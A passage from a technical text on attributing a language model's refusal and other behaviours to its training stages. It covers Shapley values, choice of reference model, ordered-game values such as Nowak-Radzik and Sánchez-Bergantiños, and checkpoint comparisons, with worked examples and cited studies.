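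Excluding a pipeline is the only option when there is no model to test, as with post-training that has no pretrained model to start from. If a model exists but works badly, the developer should set a cutoff for exclusion before seeing the refusal scores. For example, the developer could exclude any pipeline that gives a valid answer to fewer than half of a set of harmless questions. The cutoff should apply to a particular pipeline and task, not to a type of stage. In *ACLArena*, a blanket rule that RL can't run without SFT would have been right for search but wrong for mathematics and instruction following.

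## Choosing the reference model for the empty coalition

The Shapley value divides a total among the stages, and the size of that total depends on where the developer starts counting. In the refusal example, the finished model refuses 80% of harmful requests, but SFT's 45 points and DPO's 25 add up to only 70, because the base model already refused 10%. When the empty coalition has a score of its own, the efficiency condition becomes:

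$$\sum_{i \in N} \varphi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

The reference model is the model whose score the developer uses for $v(\varnothing)$. Game theorists can usually set $v(\varnothing)$ to zero, since a market with no traders, for example, earns nothing. But a language model that has skipped every stage still gets some score on any test. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* uses the model before any preference training, so it divides the change in score since that point among the nine data sources.

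### Four candidates

| Reference model | Question the values answer | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialized weights | Which stages produced this behaviour, starting from nothing? | Almost nothing, only the model's architecture |
| The pretrained base model | What did post-training change? | Everything the model learned in pretraining |
| The base model after neutral training of equal length | What did the content of the post-training data change? | The effects of training for longer on any data |
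| An earlier release | How does this version differ from the last one? | Everything the two versions share |

Developers of base models already use neutral training as a baseline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open models. To test a new dataset, the team usually trained a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, which removes the effect of simply training for longer.

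The team didn't use this reference for every dataset. One set of rewritten mathematics pages raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points over the checkpoint before the run. A set of reasoning examples raised it by 8.4 points over a web-only run. We can't tell from these two numbers which dataset helped more, because the 27.4 points include whatever the web text and the extra training contributed.

The length of the neutral training matters as well. On HumanEval, a programming test, a web-only run of 5 billion tokens scored 7.9% and one of 10 billion tokens scored 16.0%. The two runs may have started from different checkpoints, but the gap is large enough to justify matching the length.

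The skip protocol often determines the reference model, because the empty coalition is the pipeline with every stage skipped. If skipping a stage means running nothing in its place, the reference is the base model. If it means substituting neutral training, the reference is the base model after neutral training in place of every stage. A developer who uses neutral training for the empty coalition but not for the other coalitions mixes the effect of that training into every stage's value.

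### What a new reference changes

Suppose the developer scores a different model as the reference but leaves all the training runs alone. The reference score enters each stage's Shapley value once, in the marginal contribution to the empty coalition, which has weight $0!\,(n-1)!/n! = 1/n$. If the new reference scores $\delta$ higher than the old one, every stage's value falls by the same amount:

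$$\varphi_i^{\text{new}} = \varphi_i^{\text{old}} - \frac{\delta}{n}$$

The ranking of the stages stays the same, and so do the gaps between them. The signs and ratios can change. Checkpoint differences behave differently, because only the first stage's difference includes the reference score:

| Reference score (%) | SFT, Shapley | DPO, Shapley | SFT, checkpoint difference | DPO, checkpoint difference |
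|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 (base model) | 45 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 70 | 15 | −5 | −30 | 40 |

SFT gets 1.8 times as many points as DPO when the base model is the reference, and three times as many when the reference scores 40%. The leave-one-stage-out effects are 60 points for SFT and 40 for DPO in every row, because they compare the full pipeline with pipelines that still contain a stage.

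The last row could describe a developer that compares its new model with an earlier release that refused 70% of harmful requests. DPO gets −5 points, although it raised the refusal rate both times the developer added it. The earlier release's refusal rate was 60 points higher than the new base model's, which lowers each stage's attribution by 30 points. A stage that changed nothing would get −30 points. If the new pipeline didn't start from the earlier release, the developer should keep the base model as the reference and report the earlier release's score separately.

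If the new pipeline did start from the earlier release, that model is both the reference and the starting point of every run. Changing the starting point can change the worth of every coalition, so the $\delta/n$ rule no longer applies and the developer must retrain the models.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that what RL adds to a model can't be separated from what the model could do beforehand. In tests on three small models, some checkpoints could carry out every step of a task but gained nothing from RL, because they never combined the steps into a complete solution for RL to reward. After modest supervised training on combining the steps, RL improved them substantially. The same RL stage could therefore have a value near zero with one starting model and a large value with another.

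*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, contains a similar comparison. Some of its base models went through annealing, a final stretch of pretraining on selected data while the learning rate falls. Instruction models built on the annealed base models did much better than those built on the others.

### Pretraining as a player

To give pretraining a value of its own, the developer has to make it a player and move the reference back to random weights. The refusal example then has eight coalitions, four of them without pretraining. Suppose all four score 0. The Shapley values become:

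| Stage | Base model as reference | Random weights as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Not a player | 40 |
| SFT | 45 | 25 |
| DPO | 25 | 15 |
| **Total** | **70** | **80** |

Pretraining gets the most credit for refusals, although the base model refuses only 10% of harmful requests. Splitting the total into Harsanyi dividends, as before, shows where pretraining's other 30 points come from:

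| Group | Dividend | To pretraining | To SFT | To DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretraining and SFT | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Pretraining and DPO | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All three | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Neither SFT nor DPO achieves anything without pretraining, so every group with a nonzero dividend includes pretraining. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the stages in the group, so pretraining receives an equal share of every dividend.

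Giving pretraining a large share of the credit for refusal is correct, but it answers a question that few people would ask. Pretraining would also get a large share for writing poems or doing arithmetic, because a model can't do those without it either. If the effects of the later stages add up, pretraining gets the base model's own score plus exactly half of the gain from post-training, whatever the behaviour. An auditor who suspects that something in the pretraining data taught the model to refuse would learn more from the base model's own score, or from a run that leaves out the suspect data.

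With three or more later stages, adding pretraining as a player can also change their ranking. Suppose stage A adds 12 points on its own, while B and C add nothing separately but 22 points together. With the base model as the reference, A gets 12 points and B and C get 11 each. With pretraining as a player, A gets 6 and B and C get about 7.3 each, because pretraining gets half of A's points but only a third of the pair's.

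The four scores of 0 are also a convention. Amazon's SFT stage for Rufus-Air used nine million examples, and a model trained on those from random weights would probably learn some language. Few developers would pay for that run just to get one coalition's score.

### A random model can look safe

A model with random weights produces noise. Like the gibberish in the DPO-only example, noise scores 100% on a test that counts responses without harmful content.

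Suppose the base model scores 30% on this test, the finished model 90%, and a model with random weights 100%. The total credit to divide among the post-training stages is 60 points if the base model is the reference. With random weights as the reference, the total for all the stages is −10, so the attribution would be that together they made the model less safe.

The developer could make pretraining a player and treat all of post-training as one stage. Post-training without pretraining would still leave the model producing noise, so that coalition also scores 100%. Pretraining then lowers the score by 70 points if it joins first and by 10 if it joins last, for an average of −40. Post-training adds nothing to the random model and 60 points to the base model, for an average of 30. It loses half its credit because half of the calculation measures its effect on a model that was already incapable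 of harm.

The total of −10 is correct, since almost any useful model is more dangerous than noise. But the developer can learn very little from it about whether the safety training worked.

A developer who needs random weights as the reference should choose a score on which a model that outputs noise does badly. One option is to average the share of harmful requests that the model clearly refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers properly. Researchers sometimes convert percentages to log-odds, but if the random model never refuses, the log-odds of its refusal rate are minus infinity, so there is no finite total to divide among the training stages.

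Prompts can also change the reference score. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. In a comment, its author adds a test of Pythia 12B, an older open model. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense when given a plain prompt that labelled the two speakers. It refused all of them when the prompt introduced the assistant as helpful and polite, although many refusals were incompetent. This is another reason to give every model the same prompt and to read some of the reference model's answers before trusting its score.

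### Instruction data in base models

The base model is the obvious reference for most questions about post-training. But many developers now put instruction data into the last part of pretraining, so using the base model as the reference can wrongly suggest that all earlier training was ordinary text prediction.

This part is often called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include text formatted as instructions. *Olmo 3* describes its mid-training mix in unusual detail. About 6% of the 100 billion tokens are instruction data, including examples from Tülu 3, a dataset made for SFT, and about 8% are reasoning traces written by other models. The team included both to prepare the model for post-training, and still calls the result a base model.

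They also measured the effect by training two models on an intermediate version of the mix, one with the instruction data and reasoning traces and one without, using the same number of tokens. The average score across the base-model tests was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without, and the mathematics scores were 48.7 and 43.1. An attribution that starts from the model trained with them counts the 5.6-point gain in mathematics as pretraining, although the data that produced it resemble post-training data.

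Instruction data in a base model's training can be hard to detect from the model's outputs. The Olmo team found that when the instruction examples included the special markers that separate chat turns, the model began producing those markers in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0%, mostly because the test could no longer parse the answers. The team therefore removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines. So a base model that doesn't know the chat format may still have seen a lot of instruction data.

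Other developers report similar practices:

- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose mid-training builds on the same Olmo mix, so it inherits the instruction data.
- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes an SFT category in its annealing data, with reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks.
- *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a model whose annealing data were 20% instruction-style text.
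- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) says that annealing mixes typically contain more instruction data than earlier pretraining. Its own mix includes some so that the models know the format of the test.

Using an earlier checkpoint doesn't always give a reference model untouched by instruction data. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a recipe that includes instruction data from the first step of pretraining, so no checkpoint is free of it.

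Arcee AI, an American developer, has released a model called TrueBase for people who want a cleaner starting point than its ordinary base model. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the ordinary base comes from the end of a run of 17 trillion tokens, while TrueBase comes from the same run at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data or annealing. The model card for the ordinary base says that it, too, comes before any instruction tuning. That can be accurate even if the pretraining mix contained instruction data, because instruction tuning usually means a separate stage.

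However, the two Arcee models also differ by 7 trillion tokens and by annealing. *Olmo 3* warns that the learning rate strongly affects a model's scores in the middle of a run, so a checkpoint from before annealing may score badly for reasons unrelated to instruction data. A fairer reference would be the earlier checkpoint after a short anneal on web text alone, like the Olmo team's web-only runs.

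A refusal from a base model doesn't prove that the model was trained on instruction data. Pythia refused some requests even though its training data, the Pile, is a text collection from 2020.

### The objection that the choice is arbitrary

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that choices like these undermine the claim that the Shapley value is fair. They write about valuing training examples, but the argument also applies to stages. The developer has one real model, trained on all the data. The other coalitions' scores depend on what the developer decides would have happened without some of that data, and several answers may be equally defensible.

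Their example is a regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records. The standard method doesn't work with fewer than 100 records, so an analyst might use a different method for small subsets or give those subsets the same score as no data. The model trained on all 1,000 records is the same either way, but the values of the records change. Giving every coalition without pretraining a score of 0 is the same kind of choice.

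Diehl and Wilson measured how much this matters on five public datasets. They treated every subset below a cutoff size as untrained, and varied the cutoff from zero to a tenth of the dataset. On a set of credit records, this changed the typical record's share by about five times the average share, and some records' shares by up to fifteen times the average. They also prove that someone who wanted to favour particular contributors could search many such choices with little extra effort.

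The scale of the score also affects the attribution. Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models the same way, but they can divide the credit differently. A change of scale can reverse the ranking of the stages only if the pipeline has three or more, because with two stages the solo scores decide the ranking.

One reply is that the question being asked often narrows the choice. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who wants a particular balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, which makes that balance the only sensible score. The paper agrees that the choice is open in other cases, and proposes measuring how much the result depends on it.

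In their own measurements, the effect of changing the score depended on the dataset. They ranked training examples by Shapley value, once with accuracy as the score and once with F1, another common measure of a classifier. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite, was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on the credit records. Changing the learning algorithm also changed the rankings, though less than changing the score did.

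We think Diehl and Wilson are right that no set of values is neutral, but this doesn't make every attribution useless. A developer who asks how post-training changed refusals on a fixed set of prompts has already settled much of what Diehl and Wilson call arbitrary. The effect of changing the reference model is also easier to check than the effects of most other choices, because the $\delta/n$ rule gives it exactly. It is worth checking because it is larger with fewer players. If a new reference scores 20 points higher, each of 1,000 training examples loses 0.02 points, while each of two stages loses 10.

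### A rule for choosing

The developer should first list the stages whose effects they want to measure, then apply the skip protocol to all of them and use the resulting model as the reference. For a question about post-training, this is usually the released base model, or the base model after neutral training if neutral training replaces missing stages. Pretraining should be a player only if someone wants to divide credit between it and the later stages. Otherwise, the developer can list the base model's score separately, as in "10 points from before post-training, 45 from SFT and 25 from DPO."

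The developer should choose the reference model before seeing the Shapley values, and publish the model's score and the total alongside those values. If the reference model gives mostly invalid answers, the test needs a different scoring method or prompt, applied to every model.

Checking a second reference takes little extra work, because the developer only has to test one more model and subtract $\delta/n$ from each value. If the base model has seen instruction data, a good second reference is an earlier checkpoint annealed on web text. The difference between the two reference scores belongs on a separate line for mid-training, since neither SFT nor DPO caused it. To find out how SFT and DPO would have worked without mid-training, the developer would have to rerun them from the earlier checkpoint.

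It is also worth reporting how high the reference score would have to be for a stage's value to reach zero:

$$v(\varnothing) + n\,\varphi_i$$

DPO's contribution looks negative if the reference model refuses more than 10 + 2 × 25 = 60% of harmful requests. For SFT, this threshold is 100%, so no reference model can make its contribution negative.

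## Choosing an attribution rule that respects order

Once the developer has the scores and a reference model, they need a rule for turning the scores into credit. In the refusal example, the gains over the base model are 30 points for SFT alone, 10 for DPO alone, 70 for SFT then DPO, and 40 for DPO then SFT. Five rules divide the credit in five different ways:

| Rule | SFT | DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
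| Checkpoint differences | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Leave-one-stage-out effects | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Shapley value in the deployed order | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Nowak-Radzik value | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Sánchez-Bergantiños value | 37.5 | 17.5 | 55 |

Checkpoint differences put DPO 10 points ahead. Every other rule puts SFT ahead, by 5 to 20 points.

With two stages, every rule credits each stage with the points it gains alone, 30 for SFT and 10 for DPO. The rules differ only in how they divide the points from the interaction between the stages. The interaction adds 30 points when SFT runs first and none when DPO runs first.

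### Rules that use only the deployed order

Number the stages 1 to $n$ in the deployed order. The checkpoint difference for stage $k$ is:

$$c_k = v_g(1,\dots,k) - v_g(1,\dots,k-1)$$

One rule credits each stage with the change in score while that stage ran. These changes always add up to the full gain, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. DPO gets all 30 points of the interaction because it ran second.

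The leave-one-stage-out effect of stage $k$ is:

$$\ell_k = v_g(1,\dots,n) - v_g(1,\dots,k-1,k+1,\dots,n)$$

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much the finished model would lose if we had skipped a stage. Removing either stage destroys their 30-point interaction, so each stage is credited with all 30 points, and the credits add up to 100 although there are only 70 points to share. When stages overlap, the total can be too small, because each stage partly makes up for the other's absence. These effects are useful for a decision about one stage, but they don't divide the total gain among the stages.

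The Shapley value in the deployed order splits the interaction equally, 15 points each.

The choice of rule also matters with real scores. In the dynamic programming study, SFT and GRPO have nearly equal checkpoint differences, 25.0 and 24.2 points, but their Shapley values are 29.9 and 19.3.

### Two values for ordered games

The other two rules in the table also use the score for DPO followed by SFT. Nowak and Radzik assume that a new player always joins at the end. Michalak and colleagues call this perhaps the most natural assumption. If $\pi$ is an order of all $n$ stages and $\pi_{<i}$ is the sequence of stages before stage $i$, the Nowak-Radzik value is:

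$$\varphi_i^{NR} = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v_g(\pi_{<i}, i) - v_g(\pi_{<i})\bigr]$$

| Order of training | SFT adds | DPO adds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO | 30 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| DPO, SFT | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 |
| **Average** | **30** | **25** |

Each row is a training run that the developer could carry out, so a stage's value is the average of its checkpoint differences over every order. This is the amount the stage would add, on average, if the order were picked at random.

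Sánchez and Bergantiños (1997) let the new player join at any position. Let $T$ be a sequence of the $s$ stages in a set $S$, and let $(T,i)^h$ be the same sequence with stage $i$ inserted at position $h$. Their value is:

$$\varphi_i^{SB} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!} \left[\frac{1}{s!\,(s+1)} \sum_{T} \sum_{h=1}^{s+1} \bigl(v_g((T,i)^h) - v_g(T)\bigr)\right]$$

The inner sums run over every order $T$ of the set $S$ and every position $h$. Inserting SFT into a pipeline that contains only DPO adds 60 points if SFT goes first and 30 if it goes last, for an average of 45. Averaging that with the 30 points SFT adds alone gives SFT a value of 37.5. DPO adds 10 points before SFT and 40 after it, for an average of 25, and averaging that with the 10 points it adds alone gives DPO a value of 17.5. The value measures how much a stage adds, on average, when inserted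 at a random position in a random pipeline.

The two rules treat preparation differently. Suppose we replace SFT with a stage that only teaches the answer format. It adds nothing alone or after DPO, but DPO gains 70 points when it runs after this stage, compared with 10 without it. The results are:

| Rule | Format stage | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint differences | 0 | 70 |
| Leave-one-stage-out effects | 60 | 70 |
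| Shapley value in the deployed order | 30 | 40 |
| Nowak-Radzik value | 0 | 40 |
| Sánchez-Bergantiños value | 15 | 25 |

The Nowak-Radzik value gives the format stage nothing because the score never changes while that stage runs. This follows from its null-player axiom, which counts a player as null if it adds nothing when it joins last. Sánchez and Bergantiños count a player as null only if it adds nothing at any position. Both values also satisfy additivity and a version of efficiency that uses the average score over all orders. Sánchez and Bergantiños also need a symmetry axiom to uniquely determine their value.

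Feng, Driessen and Still, in *Consistency to the Values for Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, prefer the Sánchez-Bergantiños axioms because the axioms account for every position a player could take. That seems fair when any position is possible, but some positions make little sense for training stages, such as running SFT at its usual high learning rate after all the other stages.

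Some rules compromise between the two values. Van den Brink, Gonzalez Arangueena and colleagues (2014), in *Order monotonic solutions for generalized characteristic functions*, consider games in which a group produces something only if its members enter in one particular order. They require that earlier members get no more than later ones, and describe several families of rules that meet this condition. At one extreme is the Nowak-Radzik value, which gives everything to the last member, and at the other is the Sánchez-Bergantiños value, which gives all members equal shares. No rule in these families can give an early stage more than an equal share for making the later ones possible.

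### The Sánchez-Bergantiños value is a Shapley value

Sánchez and Bergantiños observed that their value equals the ordinary Shapley value of the average game, in which the worth of a set $S$ is $\bar v(S)$, its mean score over all orders.

To prove it, take a set $S$ of $s$ stages that doesn't include stage $i$. There are $s!$ orders of $S$, and each has $s+1$ positions where $i$ could go, which makes $(s+1)!$ sequences. Every order of $S \cup \{i\}$ appears among them exactly once, because deleting $i$ from such an order leaves exactly one order of $S$ and one position for $i$. The average of the first term over all orders and positions is therefore $\bar v(S \cup \{i\})$. The second term doesn't depend on the position, so its average is $\bar v(S)$. This gives:

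$$\frac{1}{s!\,(s+1)} \sum_{T} \sum_{h=1}^{s+1} \bigl(v_g((T,i)^h) - v_g(T)\bigr) = \bar v(S \cup \{i\}) - \bar v(S)$$

The left side is the bracketed term in the Sánchez-Bergantiños formula, which multiplies that term by the Shapley weights. Replacing the term with the right side therefore gives the Shapley formula for $\bar v$.

In the refusal example, the average game scores SFT alone at 30, DPO alone at 10 and the pair at 55, the mean of the pair's scores in the two orders, 70 and 40. SFT's Shapley value is half of 30 plus half of (55 − 10), which is 37.5 again. A developer who averages scores over orders and then applies the usual Shapley formula is therefore using the Sánchez-Bergantiños value.

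### Neither ordered value divides the deployed model's gain

Both values add up to the average score over all orders:

$$\sum_{i} \varphi_i^{NR} = \sum_{i} \varphi_i^{SB} = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} v_g(\pi)$$

For the Nowak-Radzik value, the gains in any one order $\pi$ are its checkpoint differences, so they add up to $v_g(\pi)$. Averaging over the orders gives the right side. For the Sánchez-Bergantiños value, the result follows from the first proof, because Shapley values add up to the worth of the full set, and in the average game that worth is the mean over all orders.

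The total in the refusal example is 55, but the deployed model gained 70. Someone who wants to know why this model refuses harmful requests would get no explanation for the other 15 points. We think this rules out both values as the main attribution for a finished model.

The size of the gap depends on pipelines that the developer never used. Suppose DPO followed by SFT breaks the answer format, so that the model never refuses and scores 10 points below the base model. The deployed model hasn't changed, but SFT's Nowak-Radzik value falls from 30 to 5, and its Sánchez-Bergantiños value falls from 37.5 to 25. The total for the two stages falls to 30 under both rules. SFT's Shapley value in the deployed order stays at 45.

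The problem can get much worse with more stages. In an example from Michalak and colleagues, only one order of the full set produces anything. If three stages gain 60 points in the deployed order and nothing in any other arrangement, both rules divide only 10 points among the stages, because five of the six orders score zero. The Nowak-Radzik value gives all 10 to the last stage, and the Sánchez-Bergantiños value gives each stage 3.3.

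In the refusal example, the Nowak-Radzik values add up to 55 points, the average gain over orders, while the deployed order gained 70. Reporting the remaining 15 points separately, as the gain from using this order instead of a random one, is better than scaling the values up to match. It could help a developer who hasn't yet settled on an order and wants to know how much the choice matters. Multiplying by 70/55 would turn the values into about 38 and 32, but this method fails if the average over orders is zero, and it reverses every sign if the average is negative and the deployed gain is positive.

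### Precedence constraints

Many of the problems with ordered values come from including orders that nobody would run. In *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (1992), Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern dealt with a related problem, in which some players can join only after certain others. For training stages, this might mean that a coalition containing DPO also has to contain SFT.

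Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, use Faigle and Kern's value to divide the information that several variables carry about another. They show that it amounts to a plain average over the permitted joining orders. If $R$ is the set of those orders and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of players before $i$, the formula is:

$$\varphi_i^{FK} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{\pi \in R} \bigl[v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

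If every stage must follow the one before it, $R$ contains only the deployed order, and the values are the checkpoint differences. This happened when the developer declared DPO without SFT infeasible.

A partial order leaves more than one possibility. Suppose the deployed pipeline is SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the other two stages need SFT but not each other. The gains over the base model are 30 points for SFT, 70 for SFT and DPO, 50 for SFT and RLVR, and 80 for all three, with the stages always running in the deployed order:

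| Joining order | SFT adds | DPO adds | RLVR adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| SFT, RLVR, DPO | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| **Average** | **30** | **35** | **15** |

The total is 80, as it should be, and the developer has to train only one model that the deployed run didn't already produce. In the last row before the average, DPO joins the calculation last but still runs before RLVR in training, so all three stages together are worth 80 in both rows.

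However, SFT would get 30 points whatever its effect on DPO and RLVR. This follows from one of Faigle and Kern's axioms. When a group produces something only as a whole, the axiom divides the credit in proportion to each member's *hierarchical strength*, not equally. A player's hierarchical strength in a group is the share of permitted orders in which that player is the last of the group to join. Under these constraints, SFT is never the last to join a group that contains another stage, so it gets no credit for any interaction. Faigle and Kern reason that the last player to join decides whether the group forms at all. That is a reasonable view of power in a committee, but here it rewards the stage that depends on SFT and gives SFT no credit for being needed.

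Faigle and Kern's rule restricts the order in which players can join a coalition, but each coalition still has a single worth. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* (2020) combines these restrictions with a worth that depends on the order in which players join. It derives a value for such games from efficiency, linearity and a null-player condition. According to the paper, results for one kind of game don't carry over trivially to the combination.

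Suppose that running SFT, RLVR and DPO in that order gains only 60 points. DPO then adds 40 points in one permitted order and 10 in the other. Applying the Nowak-Radzik rule to just these two orders gives averages of 30 for SFT, 25 for DPO and 15 for RLVR. They add up to 70, the mean of 80 and 60, which is again 10 points short of the deployed model's gain. Permitting only the deployed order would restore the total, but it would also turn the rule back into checkpoint differences.

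### Asymmetric Shapley values

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige (2020) proposed a more flexible rule in *Asymmetric Shapley Values*. They wanted to explain a model's predictions when some of its input features cause others, and to use that knowledge in the attribution. Instead of counting all joining orders equally, they give each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with weights that add up to 1:

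$$\varphi_i^{w} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

These values still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition. They don't have to satisfy symmetry, so two players that contribute the same amount to every coalition can get different values.

For training stages, we can apply the rule to the set game in the deployed order. Let $w$ be the weight on the joining order SFT, DPO. SFT's value is then $60 - 30w$ and DPO's is $10 + 30w$:

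| Weight on SFT joining first | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 25 |
| 5/6 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 |

A weight of 1/2 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and a weight of 1 gives checkpoint differences. A weight of 0 gives SFT the whole interaction, which might be appropriate if the developer regards preparing the model for DPO as SFT's main purpose. The total is 70 in every row.

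The weights can decide which stage gets more credit, so the developer needs to choose them before seeing the scores and justify the choice. The fact that SFT ran first isn't enough justification, because the set game already accounts for training order by running every coalition's stages in that order. Putting all the weight on the same joining order is a further decision to credit the interaction to the later stage.

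### Passing credit back through layers

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, use another method to divide revenue from AI-generated images among the people who supplied the training images, models, fine-tuning work and prompts. They arrange these contributors in layers, with the prompt and the final model closest to the image, and calculate credit in three steps:

1. Calculate Shapley values separately within each layer. A coalition's worth is the similarity between the images it can produce and the finished image. The method also reduces the credit that weak contributors can earn in very small coalitions.
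2. Multiply each value by a weight that falls with the layer's distance $d$ from the finished image.
3. Rescale the results so that all contributors' shares add up to 1.

The weight in the second step is:

$$\exp\bigl(-[\eta d + \alpha \ln(1+d)]\bigr)$$

Shi and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.02 and $\alpha$ to 0.12. A layer three steps from the image then has about 88% of the weight of a layer one step away. (The published algorithm multiplies by this weight twice, which may be a slip.)

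The paper's argument for the weight starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that further processing can't add information about a source. The theorem makes some decline plausible but doesn't imply this formula. It also concerns how much information survives, while credit depends on how much worse the result would have been without a contributor. The paper doesn't prove that the final division is fair or that it is the only one consistent with a set of axioms.

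The evidence for the distance weight is also weak. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to judge how much each contributor mattered, chose $\eta$ and $\alpha$ to fit those judgments, and then measured the method's accuracy against the same judgments. Adding the weight reduced the error from 0.115 to 0.108 for one image and from 0.168 to 0.144 for another. It didn't change how well the method's ranking of contributors matched the volunteers' for either image.

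AME is a poor fit for training stages because it treats each layer as a separate game. In a pipeline of SFT and DPO, each layer would have one player, which would get that layer's entire worth. The method never compares DPO with and without SFT, so it can't show whether SFT made DPO more effective.

### What checkpoint differences miss

Checkpoint differences are the cheapest rule, since the developer only has to test models that the deployed run already produced. Their main weakness is that they give a stage no credit for preparing later ones, and no blame for making later ones less effective. The missing amount is the difference between a stage's leave-one-stage-out effect and its checkpoint difference:

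$$\ell_k - c_k = \bigl[v_g(1,\dots,n) - v_g(1,\dots,k)\bigr] - \bigl[v_g(1,\dots,k-1,k+1,\dots,n) - v_g(1,\dots,k-1)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is what the later stages gain when stage $k$ has run, and the second is what they gain when it hasn't. The missing amount is 60 − 30 = 30 points for SFT in the refusal example, and it is always zero for the last stage. In the dynamic programming study, it was positive for SFT before GRPO and slightly negative for SFT before DPO.

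A developer might be able to ignore this problem if a stage's score reliably predicted the final result. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tests whether it does, using hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The researchers varied the SFT stage, ran RLVR on the resulting models and measured accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, which varied the number of SFT examples and how many times the model trained on them, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RLVR.

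Checkpoint differences were a worse guide to the final score with Qwen3-4B-Base. In one experiment, adding SFT examples substantially raised the score after SFT but made no difference to the final score. In another, the model scored well above the base model after SFT, but the longer SFT ran, the lower the final score after RLVR. The researchers report that a model trained with SFT can even finish substantially below one that skipped it. SFT would then have a positive checkpoint difference and a negative leave-one-stage-out effect. Its Shapley value in the deployed order is the average of the two, so it could be positive or negative.

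Using checkpoint differences would also lead people to blame the wrong stage in such a case, because RLVR's gain would look small even though the cause was the model it started from. The researchers point out that it is hard to tell whether SFT or RL is at fault for a disappointing final result, and that separate teams often run the two. If a company judged each team by its checkpoint difference, the SFT team would have an incentive to repeat its examples or choose short, easy ones. In some of these experiments, both choices improved the score after SFT but led to a worse model after RLVR.

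A different test of the same checkpoint can reveal more about how well SFT has prepared the model. The researchers compared ordinary accuracy with pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. They used each to predict how models trained on different SFT datasets would rank after RLVR:

| Model | Rank correlation using accuracy | Rank correlation using pass@64 |
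|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

A developer who can't do any extra training could report the change in pass@64 next to the change in accuracy. This would be a warning sign, not an attribution, because pass@64 is a different score. The evidence also covers only mathematics and one RL method, so it may not apply to behaviours such as refusal.

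### Checkpoint comparison on Olmo 3

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints to study training stages. They used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a public model with checkpoints from its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. They collected prompts on which the model failed to follow instructions after 1,000 steps of SFT. For each failure they analysed, they identified the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model back to following the instructions.

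Tan and colleagues then measured how strongly later checkpoints preferred the wrong token to the alternative. The average preference fell steadily through training. They also estimated how much each part of the prompt, and the answer so far, pushed the model towards the wrong token. The largest changes came during SFT, especially between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000. DPO continued the trend, and RLVR changed little.

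RLVR's small measured contribution doesn't necessarily mean that it does little for instruction following. Tan and colleagues offer two other explanations. RLVR mainly trains reasoning, so this test may not measure what RLVR does best. SFT also ran first and may have already corrected many of the failures, leaving less for RLVR to correct. Their data can't separate these explanations. That would require at least one pipeline that runs RLVR without the full SFT stage.

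The choice of prompts may also favour SFT. The sample includes only prompts that the model failed early in SFT, with a clear preference for the wrong token. Some of those failures were probably chance fluctuations that would have disappeared by the next checkpoint anyway, but SFT gets credit for fixing them. The sample leaves out prompts that the model handled correctly at step 1,000 but failed later, so the analysis can't detect damage from a later stage. A developer who wants an attribution should choose the prompts before looking at any checkpoint and keep all of them.

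These problems matter less for monitoring, one of the uses Tan and colleagues suggest, because comparing checkpoints is a good way to find out when a failure went away.

### Matching the rule to the question

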